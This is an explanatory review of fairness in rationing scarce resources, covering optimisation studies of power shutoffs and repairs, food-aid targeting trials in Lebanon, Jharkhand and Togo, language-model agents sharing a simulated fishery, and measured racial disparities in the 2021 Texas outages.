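In dry, windy weather, some utilities switch off power lines that could start a fire. The dangerous lines tend to be the same each time, so the same communities can lose power repeatedly in one season. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) tested ways to spread these outages over time. Its model grid covers parts of California, Nevada and Arizona and has 120 lines and 73 buses, the points where lines meet and local users draw power. The simulation used real fire-risk forecasts and demand patterns for ten days in June 2021.

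For each day, the software goes through four steps:

1. It finds the set of lines to switch off that best balances fire risk against lost supply.
2. It looks up how much energy each bus has lost so far. Older losses count for less, by 10% for each day that passes.
3. It solves the problem again with a fairness goal based on these running totals, and may accept up to 5% more fire risk than in step 1.
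4. It simulates the day with the chosen lines off and updates the totals.

The researchers tried three fairness goals. One minimises the largest total cut at any bus. Another penalises further cuts more heavily at buses that have already lost a lot. This second goal spread the outages much more evenly, while increasing load shedding by 1% and fire risk by 0.3%.

The third goal minimises the gap between the buses with the largest and smallest totals, and in one setting it increased load shedding by 30%. The researchers think the software cut power at some buses only to narrow the gap. If one town must lose 10 megawatt-hours and another only 4, cutting 6 more from the second town closes the gap but helps nobody. Leximin applied to service would always restore those 6 megawatt-hours.

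Adding fairness also changed which lines the software switched off, so a utility that picks the lines first and then shares out the remaining power would miss some of the improvement.

Kody and colleagues measure fairness by the energy lost at each bus, regardless of its size. A loss of 50 megawatt-hours counts the same in a small town as in a city, even if it is all of the town's supply and a tiny share of the city's. They left the effects on different populations to later work.

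### Counting people instead of buses

In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, including Molzahn (2024), added census data to a synthetic grid resembling the one in Texas. They then asked which lines a utility with a budget of $1 billion should bury so that fewer people lose power when it switches off lines in fire weather. This is an investment decision rather than an emergency order, but it shows how much the unit used to measure fairness matters.

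With no lines buried, the grid failed to supply 1.22% of all demand over five days in June 2021, and 2.52% of demand from Indigenous residents. Spending the budget to minimise total load shedding lowered these figures to 0.33% and 0.97%.

The researchers then added a rule modelled on Justice40, a US initiative under President Biden that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged areas. They tried two official indices of disadvantage and two ways of counting the 40%, by money spent or by outages avoided. Three of the four versions left Indigenous residents worse off than the plan without the rule, with up to 1.41% of their demand unmet. The best version only reduced the figure to 0.88%.

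The indices score whole census tracts, and even the tracts with the largest Indigenous share are less than 5% Indigenous, so little can be learned about this group from a tract's score. Many of the lines that serve these areas are also expensive to bury, some costing more than $100 million each, so money spent there protects few people.

The software did better when it minimised the highest percentage of unmet demand in any of five racial and ethnic groups. Unmet demand among Indigenous residents fell to between 0.75% and 0.79%. Total load shedding rose to at least 0.41% of demand, and every other group did noticeably worse than under the plan that ignored groups, except Black and Asian residents in some versions.

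Group averages leave out individual needs. Taylor, Setyawan and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids*, gave priority to vulnerable communities but noted that giving a whole census tract one ranking hides residents who depend on electrical medical equipment. Utilities can identify some of these residents from their registers. Pacific Gas & Electric in California, for example, lets customers report that they need power for medical reasons.

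### Scheduling outages by danger from heat

Another approach, used in *Consumer safety-oriented scheduling of rotating power outages during heat waves* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is to estimate the harm an outage would do through indoor heat. The researchers simulated individual buildings from their age, use, floor area, height and location, and used smart-meter data to estimate which ones had air conditioning and when people were inside. They then calculated the risk of overheating for the people on each feeder if it lost power. An algorithm ranks the feeders by this risk every hour and picks enough of them to meet the utility's target for load reduction.

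The simulation covered two substations and seven feeders of Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon. Overheating was 10.1% lower on average than under schedules drawn up without this information. The method is meant to meet the same target with different feeders, so it does not depend on supplying less power. The gain was limited because seven feeders leave few ways to rearrange the outages, and each feeder serves both safe and dangerous homes.

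This measure reflects effects on people more directly than energy lost per bus does. In *Assessing the Impacts of Power Outage on Community Overheating Risk*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Heleno and Parvania (2024) had built a similar measure that adds up the risks to individual households along each feeder. They tested it on a standard 33-node model grid.

A home without air conditioning is dangerously hot with or without power. If a measure of heat risk counted only the heat that an outage adds, such homes would look like good candidates for disconnection, although the people in them may be the poorest and most at risk. If it counted total heat, the schedule would protect these homes, but keeping their power on might do little to cool them. Basing the schedule only on danger also conflicts with equal shares, because it could cut power to the same modern, well-insulated neighbourhood day after day.

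### Machine learning as a fast substitute for an optimiser

Fairness limits make an optimisation problem larger and slower to solve. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) at the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory looked for a faster way to solve such problems. Their load-shedding problem had three fairness limits: no bus may lose a much larger share of its demand than the average bus, no two buses may differ by more than a set amount, and the cuts must not fall heavily on areas that score high on traits such as disability.

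In any one emergency, most limits in such a problem don't affect the answer. The ones that do are called "binding", and the best plan goes right up to them. Once the binding limits are known, the software can ignore the rest and solve a set of simple equations.

A small example from the paper shows how. Three areas want 20, 30 and 40 units, and two generators can supply at most 80, so the shortage is 10. The first two areas may lose no more than 10% of their demand. Suppose the software already knows that both generators will run at full power and that both areas will be at their limits. The first area then loses 2 units and the second loses 3, so the third must lose 5, or 12.5% of its demand. (The paper prints 0.1 for this share, apparently after rounding.)

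The researchers used a neural network to predict from demand which limits would be binding. They trained it on 2,500 solutions of the full problem, computed in advance with different levels of demand. They used the same 73-bus region as Kody and colleagues. On an ordinary laptop, the full problem took a median of 6.13 seconds, and the equations took 0.0003 seconds once the binding limits were known. The predictions were right 99.46% of the time for limits that were binding in only some cases.

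The test was easy because the researchers changed demand at only two of the 73 buses, and only seven patterns of binding limits appeared in all 2,500 cases. A storm can change demand everywhere and take out lines. Even with the high accuracy, about 3% of plans would contain at least one wrong prediction if the errors were independent across the six limits that switched between binding and not binding. Such a plan might overload a line or break a fairness limit. An operator could guard against this by checking each plan against the full list of limits and returning to the slow method if the plan fails.

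Speed matters most for automatic disconnection, which has to happen within seconds. Six seconds is fast enough for rotating outages that change every half hour, although the full problem would take longer to solve on a bigger grid.

Zhou and colleagues don't say how much less power is supplied when cuts are made fairer, but they warn that forcing all buses to lose exactly the same share is often uneconomical and may be impossible. Their measure uses the average traits of the area around each bus, so it doesn't account for a disabled person in an area with a low score. In practice, their limit on traits gives priority to areas with high scores, although they describe it as a way to make cuts independent of traits. Neither the cuts nor the scores can be negative, so the software can satisfy a strict limit only by cutting less or by moving cuts to areas with low scores.

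### Restoring power after a disaster

The same conflict arises when repair crews are scarce. In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) simulated a 33-bus grid with six lines broken by a disaster and ten crew members to repair them over 24 hours. The cheapest plan repairs the lines that restore the most demand and leaves one small area dark for 17 hours. A plan that puts the worst-served bus first reconnects that area after 10 hours.

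The fairer plan delivers 5.8% less electricity and costs 52% more. Cost rises by a much larger percentage because it consists largely of a penalty of $2,000 per megawatt-hour of unserved energy. The cheapest plan leaves little demand unserved, so a small increase in unserved energy adds a large percentage to the cost. When the researchers capped the increase in cost at 25%, the software found a compromise that delivered only 1% less electricity than the cheapest plan and cost 8.6% more. The worst-served bus then got about 42% of its demand over the day, compared with 29% under the cheapest plan and 58% under the fairest.

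Stronger fairness sometimes led to a smaller loss of supply. Putting the worst-off first lost 5.8%, while an intermediate setting of alpha-fairness, with α = 2, lost 9.7%. When the researchers gave every bus the same demand, the loss rose steadily with α, up to 14%. The fairness formula uses the share of demand met at each bus, while the loss depends on the amount, so the loss does not always rise with fairness when buses differ in demand.

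Mao and colleagues also gave priority to vulnerable areas. In some cases they kept the repair schedule the same and only changed how the available power was shared among areas already connected. They assigned the vulnerability scores at random, so the result shows that software can follow such a ranking, but not whether people who are actually vulnerable would benefit.

### How much supply fairness cost

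*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) simulated a 14-bus grid that lost its largest generator and was at least 78 megawatts short. Without a fairness limit, the optimiser put all the cuts on three buses, one of which lost nearly all its power. A strict limit on the Gini coefficient spread the cuts across the grid and increased the total cut by only 1.03 megawatts.

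| Study | Fairness between | Supply given up |
|---|---|---|
| Oluwasuji and colleagues (2019) | Homes | None compared with simpler procedures |
| Kody and colleagues | Buses, by energy lost | 1% more load shedding |
| Fang and colleagues | Buses, by share of demand lost | 1.3% more load shedding |
| Pollack and colleagues | Racial and ethnic groups | 24% more load shedding, at best |
| Zhou and colleagues | Buses, with average social traits | No figure |
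| Lawrence Berkeley | Feeders, by heat risk to occupants | No figure; the load target stays the same |
| Mao and colleagues | Buses, by share of demand met | 1% to 10% of electricity delivered |

These percentages have different bases. The 24% for Pollack and colleagues is a small increase in absolute terms, from 0.33% to 0.41% of all demand. Fang's extra megawatt is about 0.2% of the 440 megawatts that the remaining generators could supply.

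The losses are far below the theoretical worst cases, which exceed 80% with 100 users, but they may be larger on grids unlike those tested. Kody and colleagues point out that their test grid has so many generators and alternative routes that a utility could switch off many lines and still supply most users. A rural network with a single line into each valley would offer fewer fair plans, and those plans would probably lead to larger losses.

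### A food-donation rule built from people's own judgments

In all these studies, the researchers chose the fairness rule. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead asked the people affected to build it. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors such as shops to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation.

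The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff. Each saw pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation, and chose which should get the food. A machine-learning model learned each person's pattern of choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then picked whichever of the model and the rule represented them better.

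When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A recipient earns no points for last place on a list, one point for the next place up, and so on, and the recipient with the most points overall comes first. Participants also decided how much weight each group should have. A dispatcher sees the resulting list as a recommendation.

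The researchers replayed the rule on past donations and compared its allocations with those staff had made. The rule sent food to needier recipients without reducing efficiency. The process also exposed inconsistencies in staff decisions. The replay is limited because it assumes that the new recipients would have accepted the food and that volunteers would have agreed to drive there.

The fairness measure in *WeBuildAI* counts organisations and the neighbourhoods around them, not the people who eat the food. But its method uses a vote to decide how much extra travel or lost supply a fairer division is worth, which none of the models of grid fairness can determine.

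### Language models that share a scarce resource

Researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to play users in simulated shortages. Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing scenario, several copies of a model share a lake. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then discuss the results. The remaining fish breed, but if the group takes too much, the stock collapses and the run ends. Two other scenarios replace fishing with sheep grazing and factory pollution.

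Suppose the remaining fish double each month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Starting from 100 tonnes, five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 tonnes each, 25 tonnes remain and grow to 50, which is less than the 75 tonnes needed for the same catch the next month.

Most of the models tested in 2024 emptied the lake, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. They did better with a "universalisation" prompt, which asks what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) points out that this prompt also gives the sustainable amount, already calculated. The improvement may therefore be due as much to arithmetic as to moral reasoning. The study also found that large models could cooperate without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it.

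The catch can be shared unfairly even if the lake survives, because one agent may take most of the fish every month. GovSim therefore also measures inequality and over-use. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses these measures to study how relationships assigned to the agents affect cooperation in groups of three and five. Its four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these experiments are weak evidence about what current models would do.

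Other researchers have asked language models to divide goods among people rather than compete for them. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared the models' divisions with people's choices in the same problems. The two often differed, and the models failed to use money to even out an unequal division of goods. Some models did much better when choosing from a list of divisions than when producing their own. This suggests that a model may recognise a fair division without being able to construct one, a task that ordinary optimisers already do reliably.

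None of these experiments allocated real supplies. The load-shedding tools, river orders and food-aid scores described earlier do not rely on language models either.

### What a simulation leaves out

A simulated operator has much better information than a real one. Kody and colleagues let actual demand differ from the forecast by at most 2%. Mao and colleagues assumed that the utility knew all the damage, demand and repair needs from the first hour. In a real disaster, meters and communication links may fail along with the power, and crews may take hours to find a broken line. The outage also changes demand, because refrigerators and air conditioners all start at once when power returns. Oluwasuji and colleagues tried to include this effect but had to represent it with random numbers.

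The models also assume that people carry out every plan exactly. A fair schedule may disconnect different lines each day, and a crew has to inspect a transmission line before the utility can switch it back on. Kody and colleagues left these inspections to later work, so their 1% figure does not include any delay they cause. Operators under pressure might also prefer a familiar list to a new plan they cannot check in time.

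Public acceptance is even harder to simulate. The optimisers of Oluwasuji and colleagues gave every home more hours of power than a queue did, but some homes got up to 123 hours more than others. Households might welcome this because everyone gains, or they might prefer the queue because, although it gives them less power, anyone can check that it is fair by counting their neighbours' outages.

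## What field trials of food aid targeting found

A field trial that assigns households to allocation rules at random can show what happens to a family that loses its food, whereas a simulation can only compare who gets what under each rule. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so later differences between them come from the rules.

In Lebanon, WFP used a budget cut to run a field trial of targeting methods. Baliki and colleagues call the result the first experimental evidence on ending humanitarian food aid. WFP had given Lebanese households monthly food parcels since July 2020, during a severe economic crisis. Each household received one parcel for every two members, up to three parcels. A parcel held about 20 kilograms of rice, pasta, lentils, oil and other basics, and was worth about $32. For 2024, WFP could keep giving parcels to only 25,160 (43%) of the 58,501 households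 in the trial. Its staff were unsure which method of ranking households was best, so they tested three proxy means tests and a categorical score.

### How a proxy means test works

Analysts fit a proxy means test to a survey that records household spending, then use it to predict spending for households on a register that doesn't record it. In an invented example, predicted monthly spending per person is $130, minus $10 for each member after the first, plus $40 for a car and $15 for home internet. A family of seven with internet and no car scores 130 − 60 + 15 = $85. A widow who lives alone and owns a car scores $170. The agency helps households with the lowest scores first until the money runs out, so the family comes before the widow. Nobody checks what either household spends, so the widow would still score $170 if her car had broken down years ago and she ate one meal a day.

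In Lebanon the analysts used a survey of 3,597 households from early 2023, removing the richest quarter so that the rest would resemble aid recipients. The survey and WFP's own census of the 58,501 households had 126 traits in common. The analysts added combinations and other transformations of these traits, which brought the number of possible predictors to 293. They then selected 93 for the spending formula using LASSO, a regression method that shrinks the weights of less useful predictors towards zero, so that many drop out. A random forest, which is a more complex machine-learning method, predicted spending less well.

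The three tests draw on the same pool of traits but predict different things:

- Spending per person.
- The food consumption score, which counts the days in the past week on which a household ate each type of food. A day with meat or dairy adds four points, a day with pulses three and a day with sugar half a point.
- An index that combines spending, food consumption and the ability to cope with shocks.

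Spending was much easier to predict than diet. In households held back for testing, the spending formula explained 56% of the variation. The food formula explained only 13%, according to the table of results. The same table gives 27% for an older kind of regression, although the text describes LASSO as the most accurate method for every outcome. The survey left out three governorates for security reasons, so the formulas ranked families in the south and in Baalbek-Hermel without training data from there.

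### How the categorical score works

The categorical score was based on opinion instead of survey data. Twenty-eight people with experience of aid in Lebanon each picked and ranked up to ten criteria from a list of 55. A criterion got ten points for each first place, nine for each second place, and so on. The evaluators then scaled the totals so that no criterion added or subtracted more than 27 points. Having no income adds 27 points, and owning a car, truck or bus subtracts 27. Having a widowed, divorced or single head of household adds 23.4 points, and having a head who cannot read adds 1.2.

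Under these weights the widow and the family change places. Suppose the widow is 70, has a small pension and owns her house.

| Widow, 70, living alone | Points | Family of seven | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman heads the household | 15 | More than six members | 5.6 |
| Head is widowed | 23.4 | Income from occasional labour | 7 |
| Head is elderly | 15 | Does not own the home | 5.8 |
| At least one elderly member | 6.6 | Child under five | 3.4 |
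| Nobody of working age | 15.2 | Head cannot read | 1.2 |
| Owns a car | −27 | Crowded rooms | 1.2 |
| | | Has internet | −1 |
| **Total** | **48.2** | **Total** | **23.2** |

The widow gets 36.8 points for her age alone because three of the criteria measure nearly the same thing. Adding up votes does not correct for this overlap the way a regression normally would.

### How the trial isolated the effect of losing aid

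The evaluators randomly assigned each household to one of the four methods. Within each group they kept the 43% that the method ranked most vulnerable, about 6,290 households. They also ran all four methods on every household, so they knew which methods would have kept it.

| Methods that would keep the household | Households | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7,727 | 13% |
| All three proxy means tests, but not the categorical score | 7,753 | 13% |
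| The categorical score only | 8,219 | 14% |
| Some other combination | 19,507 | 33% |
| None | 15,295 | 26% |

The categorical score would keep 8,219 households that every other score would drop. A quarter of them were randomly assigned to the categorical group and kept their parcels, while the rest were assigned to the other groups and lost them. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the two sets of households is the effect of losing aid.

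The same comparison can be made for every household on which the four methods disagreed, 61% of the total. Households that all four would keep, or all four would cut, have no comparison group because every household in each group had the same result. Interviewers visited a sample of about 6,400 households in May and June 2024 and again in January and February 2025.

### Who kept their parcels and who appealed

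The methods in the trial often chose different households. The categorical score would keep 11,148 (44%) of the 25,156 households that the spending test would keep, while a lottery with the same number of places would have kept 43%. The three proxy means tests agreed with each other more often, but still differed on many households. Women headed 53% of the households that the categorical score chose, compared with 25% to 32% under the proxy means tests.

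Families that lost their parcels were told by text message and could appeal by phone or online. Half of them appealed under the spending test, 52% under the food consumption test and 56% under the categorical score. Of the households cut under the categorical score, 38% had below-median wealth, compared with 30% under the proxy means tests. Baliki and colleagues conclude that the categorical score is less precise.

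The wealth figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Proxy means tests use household assets as predictors, and the wealth index consists of those same kinds of assets, so the tests would be expected to do well on it. Data on how families coped are more independent of the tests. Under the proxy means tests, families that kept their parcels were still skipping meals and borrowing food more often than families that had lost theirs, which suggests that the tests had selected the needier families. There was no such gap under the categorical score. Baliki and colleagues acknowledge that the categorical score may instead have selected families who benefited more from the parcels and so had less need to skip meals.

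Households were also more likely to appeal when more of the other methods would have kept them. Appealing took little effort, and 50% of the households with the weakest case, those that no other method would have kept, did so, compared with 62% of those that three would have kept. In the smaller interview sample, most of the increase came with the first method. The rate was 47% for households that no other method would have kept, 59% for one method, and 61% for both two and three. WFP had reversed fewer than 1% of its decisions by June 2024 and reversed about another 2% after that.

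The evaluators recommend combining methods and prioritizing households that several methods select, an approach WFP has piloted in Lebanon. Combining methods plausibly works better, but the trial did not test this directly because no group received aid based on a combined score.

The trial also does not show whether people accept a simple rule more readily than a complex one. WFP sent every family it cut the same message, which did not name the method, so nobody could judge one rule as clearer than another. The higher appeal rate under the simpler score is therefore not evidence against de Soye and Saghir (2026), who argue in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* that the opaque proxy means test in Lebanon's cash aid feeds misinformation and mistrust among both Lebanese and Syrians.

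### Why different choices gave the same average

Despite these differences, average welfare was nearly the same in the four groups. Baliki and colleagues compared food consumption, food spending, life satisfaction, mental health, employment and other outcomes, and no method did consistently better. Even the test designed to find families with poor diets did not improve the average diet. The index of coping strategies runs from 0 to 56 and is higher when families skip more meals or borrow more food. In the second round, it averaged 16.0 under the categorical score and 14.9 under the spending test, a difference that is only weakly significant.

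The trial's numbers make this less surprising. Each method gave parcels to the same number of households, so the averages could differ only if one method's recipients gained more from a parcel. About 24% of all households would keep their parcels under the spending test but not under the categorical score, and about 24% would keep them under the score but not the test. Losing parcels lowered the food consumption score, which goes up to 112, by about 1.5 points. Suppose the loss lowered the score by 3 points in the first group and 1.5 in the second. Giving parcels to the first group instead of the second would then raise the average across all households by 0.24 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.36 points. With about 1,600 interviews per method, a difference that small could easily go undetected.

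An average also gives every household equal weight, so it can be the same whether a method leaves the poorest families hungry or slightly better-off ones. Equal averages are therefore weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter. A rule that gives more weight to the worst-off, as the fairness formulas do at higher values of α, would distinguish the two cases.

Other trials have had similar results. Baliki and colleagues report that proxy means tests usually identify vulnerable households slightly better than the alternatives, but without a significant difference in what the programme achieves. In one exception, Haushofer and colleagues (2025) used a random forest to predict how much each household would gain from aid instead of how poor it was. Choosing the households with the largest expected gains increased the programme's effect, but it may leave out some of the most vulnerable.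 The choice of ranking therefore depends on whether an agency wants to maximise total benefit or help the neediest households first.

### What happened to families that lost their parcels

| Effect of losing parcels | First survey round | Second round, about a year after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | 3% lower | No clear difference |
| Monthly spending on food | $13.42 higher | $11.00 higher |
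| Days a week with pulses | 0.33 fewer | 0.20 fewer |
| Index of coping strategies | 4% higher | 9% higher |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11 standard deviations lower | 0.18 lower |
| Trust in UN agencies and charities | 0.25 standard deviations lower | 0.13 lower |

A standard deviation measures how far households typically lie from the average, so 0.11 or 0.18 is a small shift.

Families replaced part of the lost food by buying more, mostly on credit. The extra spending came to about 40% of the value of one parcel, and a family of four had been receiving two. They kept up their consumption of staples such as rice and bread but ate fewer beans and lentils, an important source of protein. A year after the cut, they were borrowing food 23% more often than families who still received parcels, and they were 2 percentage points more likely to have sold productive assets.

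The households that three of the methods would have kept on aid suffered most. In the first round they had not managed to raise their food spending, while households that only one method would have kept had done so. Trust in migrants also fell at first among families who lost aid, perhaps because WFP was still helping Syrian refugees through a separate programme.

These figures probably understate the lasting harm. War with Israel escalated between the two survey rounds, and WFP began giving emergency cash to households in the affected areas that did not receive parcels. By the second round, 74% of the households that had lost their parcels had received three months of this cash.

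The trial also tested whether early warning helps. WFP chose 960 of the households it was about to cut off, told them in December 2023 that their parcels would continue until June, and reminded them in April. By early 2025 they were no better off than the families who had lost their parcels at once. The warned households spent as much of their own money on food, used the same coping strategies and were about as dissatisfied with life.

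These households had received both the warning and six more months of food, so neither left a lasting advantage. Baliki and colleagues think the families had little to save or store. How the families behaved while they waited is less clear, because the survey firm used a faulty list in the first round and reached only 31% of them.

### Letting villagers choose

An agency can also ask residents which of their neighbours are poor. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas and colleagues, 2012) tested this in 640 Indonesian villages. Each village was randomly assigned to a proxy means test, to a meeting at which residents ranked everyone from richest to poorest, or to a mixture of the two. The proxy means test was somewhat better at finding people who lived on less than $2 a day, but the difference was too small to affect poverty much in a typical programme.

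Villagers were nevertheless more satisfied where they had made the ranking themselves. Their idea of poverty seemed to differ from the spending measure. If so, some of their "errors" are disagreements about who is poor, which a survey of spending cannot resolve.

The Indonesian villagers took part in the ranking and could see how it was done, whereas the Lebanese families got a text message. This difference may matter more for acceptance than whether the rule is simple, though no trial has compared the two directly.

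### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

People listed for food aid can still go without food if they cannot prove who they are. India sells subsidised grain through local ration shops, and the state of Jharkhand introduced machines that check each customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national identity database. The software decides only whether the person at the counter matches the ration card, and does not rank anyone by need.

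The fingerprint requirement was meant to reduce leakage, the grain that disappears between the government's stores and the households. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied it using a large randomised trial and a later, non-randomised reform. They reported in the 2020 working paper that the requirement alone did not reduce leakage. It made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average household, and it cut benefits by 10% for those who had not linked an identity number to their card beforehand. The requirement probably failed to reduce leakage because a fingerprint proves that the customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over.

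The state then began using the machines' transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If the records showed that a shop should still have stock, its next delivery was smaller. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount households received, because shopkeepers who didn't have the stock shown in the records could pass the shortage on to customers.

According to the published paper, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Jharkhand had also been cancelling ration cards that it believed to be fake. The same team found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire, an Indian news site.

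The evidence of harm to people without a linked identity number comes from the randomised part of the study. The fall in leakage came with the later reform, which started everywhere at about the same time, so other changes could have contributed to it. Press summaries gave the impression that fingerprint checks had reduced corruption in a randomised trial. Drèze and colleagues objected to this in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, and they were right about the evidence.

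### Choosing recipients from phone records in Togo

Jharkhand and Lebanon both had lists of households to work from. Togo had none when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, and its last census was nine years old. The government launched Novissi, a cash programme that people joined by phone, and first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé. To extend it to the rural poor, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers who used machine learning to choose the recipients. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method:

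1. An existing map, which machine learning had produced from satellite images, estimates wealth in squares 2.4 kilometres wide. From it the researchers identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts.
2. Interviewers phoned 8,915 mobile subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons and asked about their homes and belongings.
3. An algorithm learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty in this sample.
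4. The algorithm scored the other subscribers. Those who registered and fell below the cut-off received money, and the budget was enough for 29% of people in the eligible areas.

Besides calls and texts, the records include the time and amount of mobile data use and, for each mobile money transfer, the two phone numbers, the sum and both people's balances, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024). *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that each eligible person in the rural phase received five monthly payments by mobile money.

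The study of Novissi's rural phase tested how well each targeting method predicted who was poor. The researchers used survey data on poverty to work out whom each method would have chosen, but did not randomly assign people to methods. The table gives exclusion errors, the share of the poorest 29% whom each method would miss.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
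| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) first | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test with a full registry | No data | 37% |

Machine learning did better than geographic targeting in both settings, with exclusion errors 4% to 21% lower (2 to 14 percentage points). In the national simulation, its errors were 9% to 35% higher (4 to 13 points) than those of methods that need a full registry of households. The proxy means test in that comparison had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers fitted it to fresh data, and such tests become less accurate over time.

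The phone model still missed about half of the poor. In the national simulation, paying farm workers first did slightly better and needed no phone records. In the rural comparison, interviewers could not measure consumption by phone, so "poor" means a low score on a proxy means test, which explains only about 48% of the variation in actual consumption. The 53% error is therefore measured against another estimate. The model's advantage was largest inside the poorest cantons, where most people live in similar places and do similar work, so location and occupation show little about who is poorest.

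### Bias between groups, and people the model never saw

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the phone model ranked some groups as richer than they were. Women were not systematically more likely than men to be wrongly left out, and the model did not produce large errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or types of household. None of the methods matched each group's true share of the poor exactly, and the geographic ones were furthest off. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) points out that the model works better in some regions than in others.

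The bias check covered only the 4,171 of 6,171 households in the national survey that researchers could match to phone records. People without phones could not receive Novissi. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so a programme can reach fewer women even if its model treats women and men equally.

Registration was another barrier. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of them succeeded, after four attempts on average. About 29% of voters were therefore registered. If poor people registered at the same rate and the model identified 47% of those who did, the programme reached roughly one poor voter in seven. A perfect model would have about doubled that share, and registering everyone would have more than tripled it if there had been enough money to pay all who qualified.

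### How phone models age, and whether people can game them

Phone-based targeting becomes less accurate as people's phone use and finances change. When the Togo researchers used a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, predictive accuracy fell by 4% to 6%, and the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10% to 14%. These losses are nearly as large as the model's whole advantage over geographic targeting. An agency that wants to keep that advantage has to repeat the survey, which weakens the case for phone data as a cheap substitute for one. Baliki and colleagues note that proxy means tests also depend on regular large surveys for their accuracy.

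There is less evidence on whether people game the scores. Aiken and colleagues warn that people could manipulate a simple rule, such as paying whoever spends least on calls, if a programme used it repeatedly. People in Togo had little chance to do this, because the scores were based on phone use from March to September 2020, before registration for the rural phase opened in November. If a programme recalculated its scores every year, people would have a reason to call less or use a second SIM card. A model that combines many features is harder to manipulate, but its decisions are also harder to explain to families who are refused aid.

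*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested whether phone records could identify the "ultra-poor" households that a government programme in Afghanistan was meant to help. This was a hard test because 62% of the other households were also below the national poverty line. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the phone model ranked a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen other household 68% of the time. Ranking by assets was right 73% of the time and ranking by consumption 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

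## What statistical studies show about who was cut off

Food agencies have records of the families they drop, but utilities rarely publish which homes they disconnect, so researchers reconstruct outages from satellite images, phone signals, surveys and county totals, and compare them with census data. Most of this work concerns Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power plants and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered days of power cuts. Most of the studies found that some ethnic minorities had more or longer outages, though which minorities and by how much varied between studies. Few found that poorer areas fared worse.

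### The first estimate for Texas

In *Frozen Out in Texas*, Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues used satellite images of lights at night, with pixels about 450 metres wide. They compared each pixel's brightness during the storm with its average over the previous six months, and counted the pixel as dark if it was at least two standard deviations below that average. They then calculated the share of dark pixels in each census block group, an area that in Texas typically has fewer than 2,000 people.

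In the areas with the largest minority populations (everyone except non-Hispanic white people), 47% of people lost power, compared with 10% to 11% in predominantly white areas. Income made much less difference. Among areas with large minority populations, poor ones were 20% more likely to lose power than wealthy ones.

The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate, because the measurements were rough. Snow reflects light, so Texas as a whole looked 35% brighter during the storm than in January, even with millions of homes dark. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the brightness of every pixel in a snowy county by the same number. Their method detected 3.1 million customers without power, while utilities reported 4.6 million. The two sets of county figures had a correlation of only 0.57. Carvallo and colleagues also warned that the method flags some lit areas as dark.

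### Better images and a smaller gap

Zeal Shah, who had worked on the first estimate, improved the method with colleagues in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (2023). They used a year of nightly images as the baseline, removed cloudy and moonlit nights, and corrected for snow separately in each county. They chose the threshold for counting a pixel as dark by comparing their results with utility reports. The new estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the county figures and explained 83% of the variation between Austin's ZIP codes. In Houston, the method found 73% of the places where voltage sensors had recorded an outage.

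The gap shrank with these better data. About 33% of people lost power in the areas with the largest minority populations, compared with 18% to 19% in the whitest areas. An average of 22% to 24% of people lost power at every income level.

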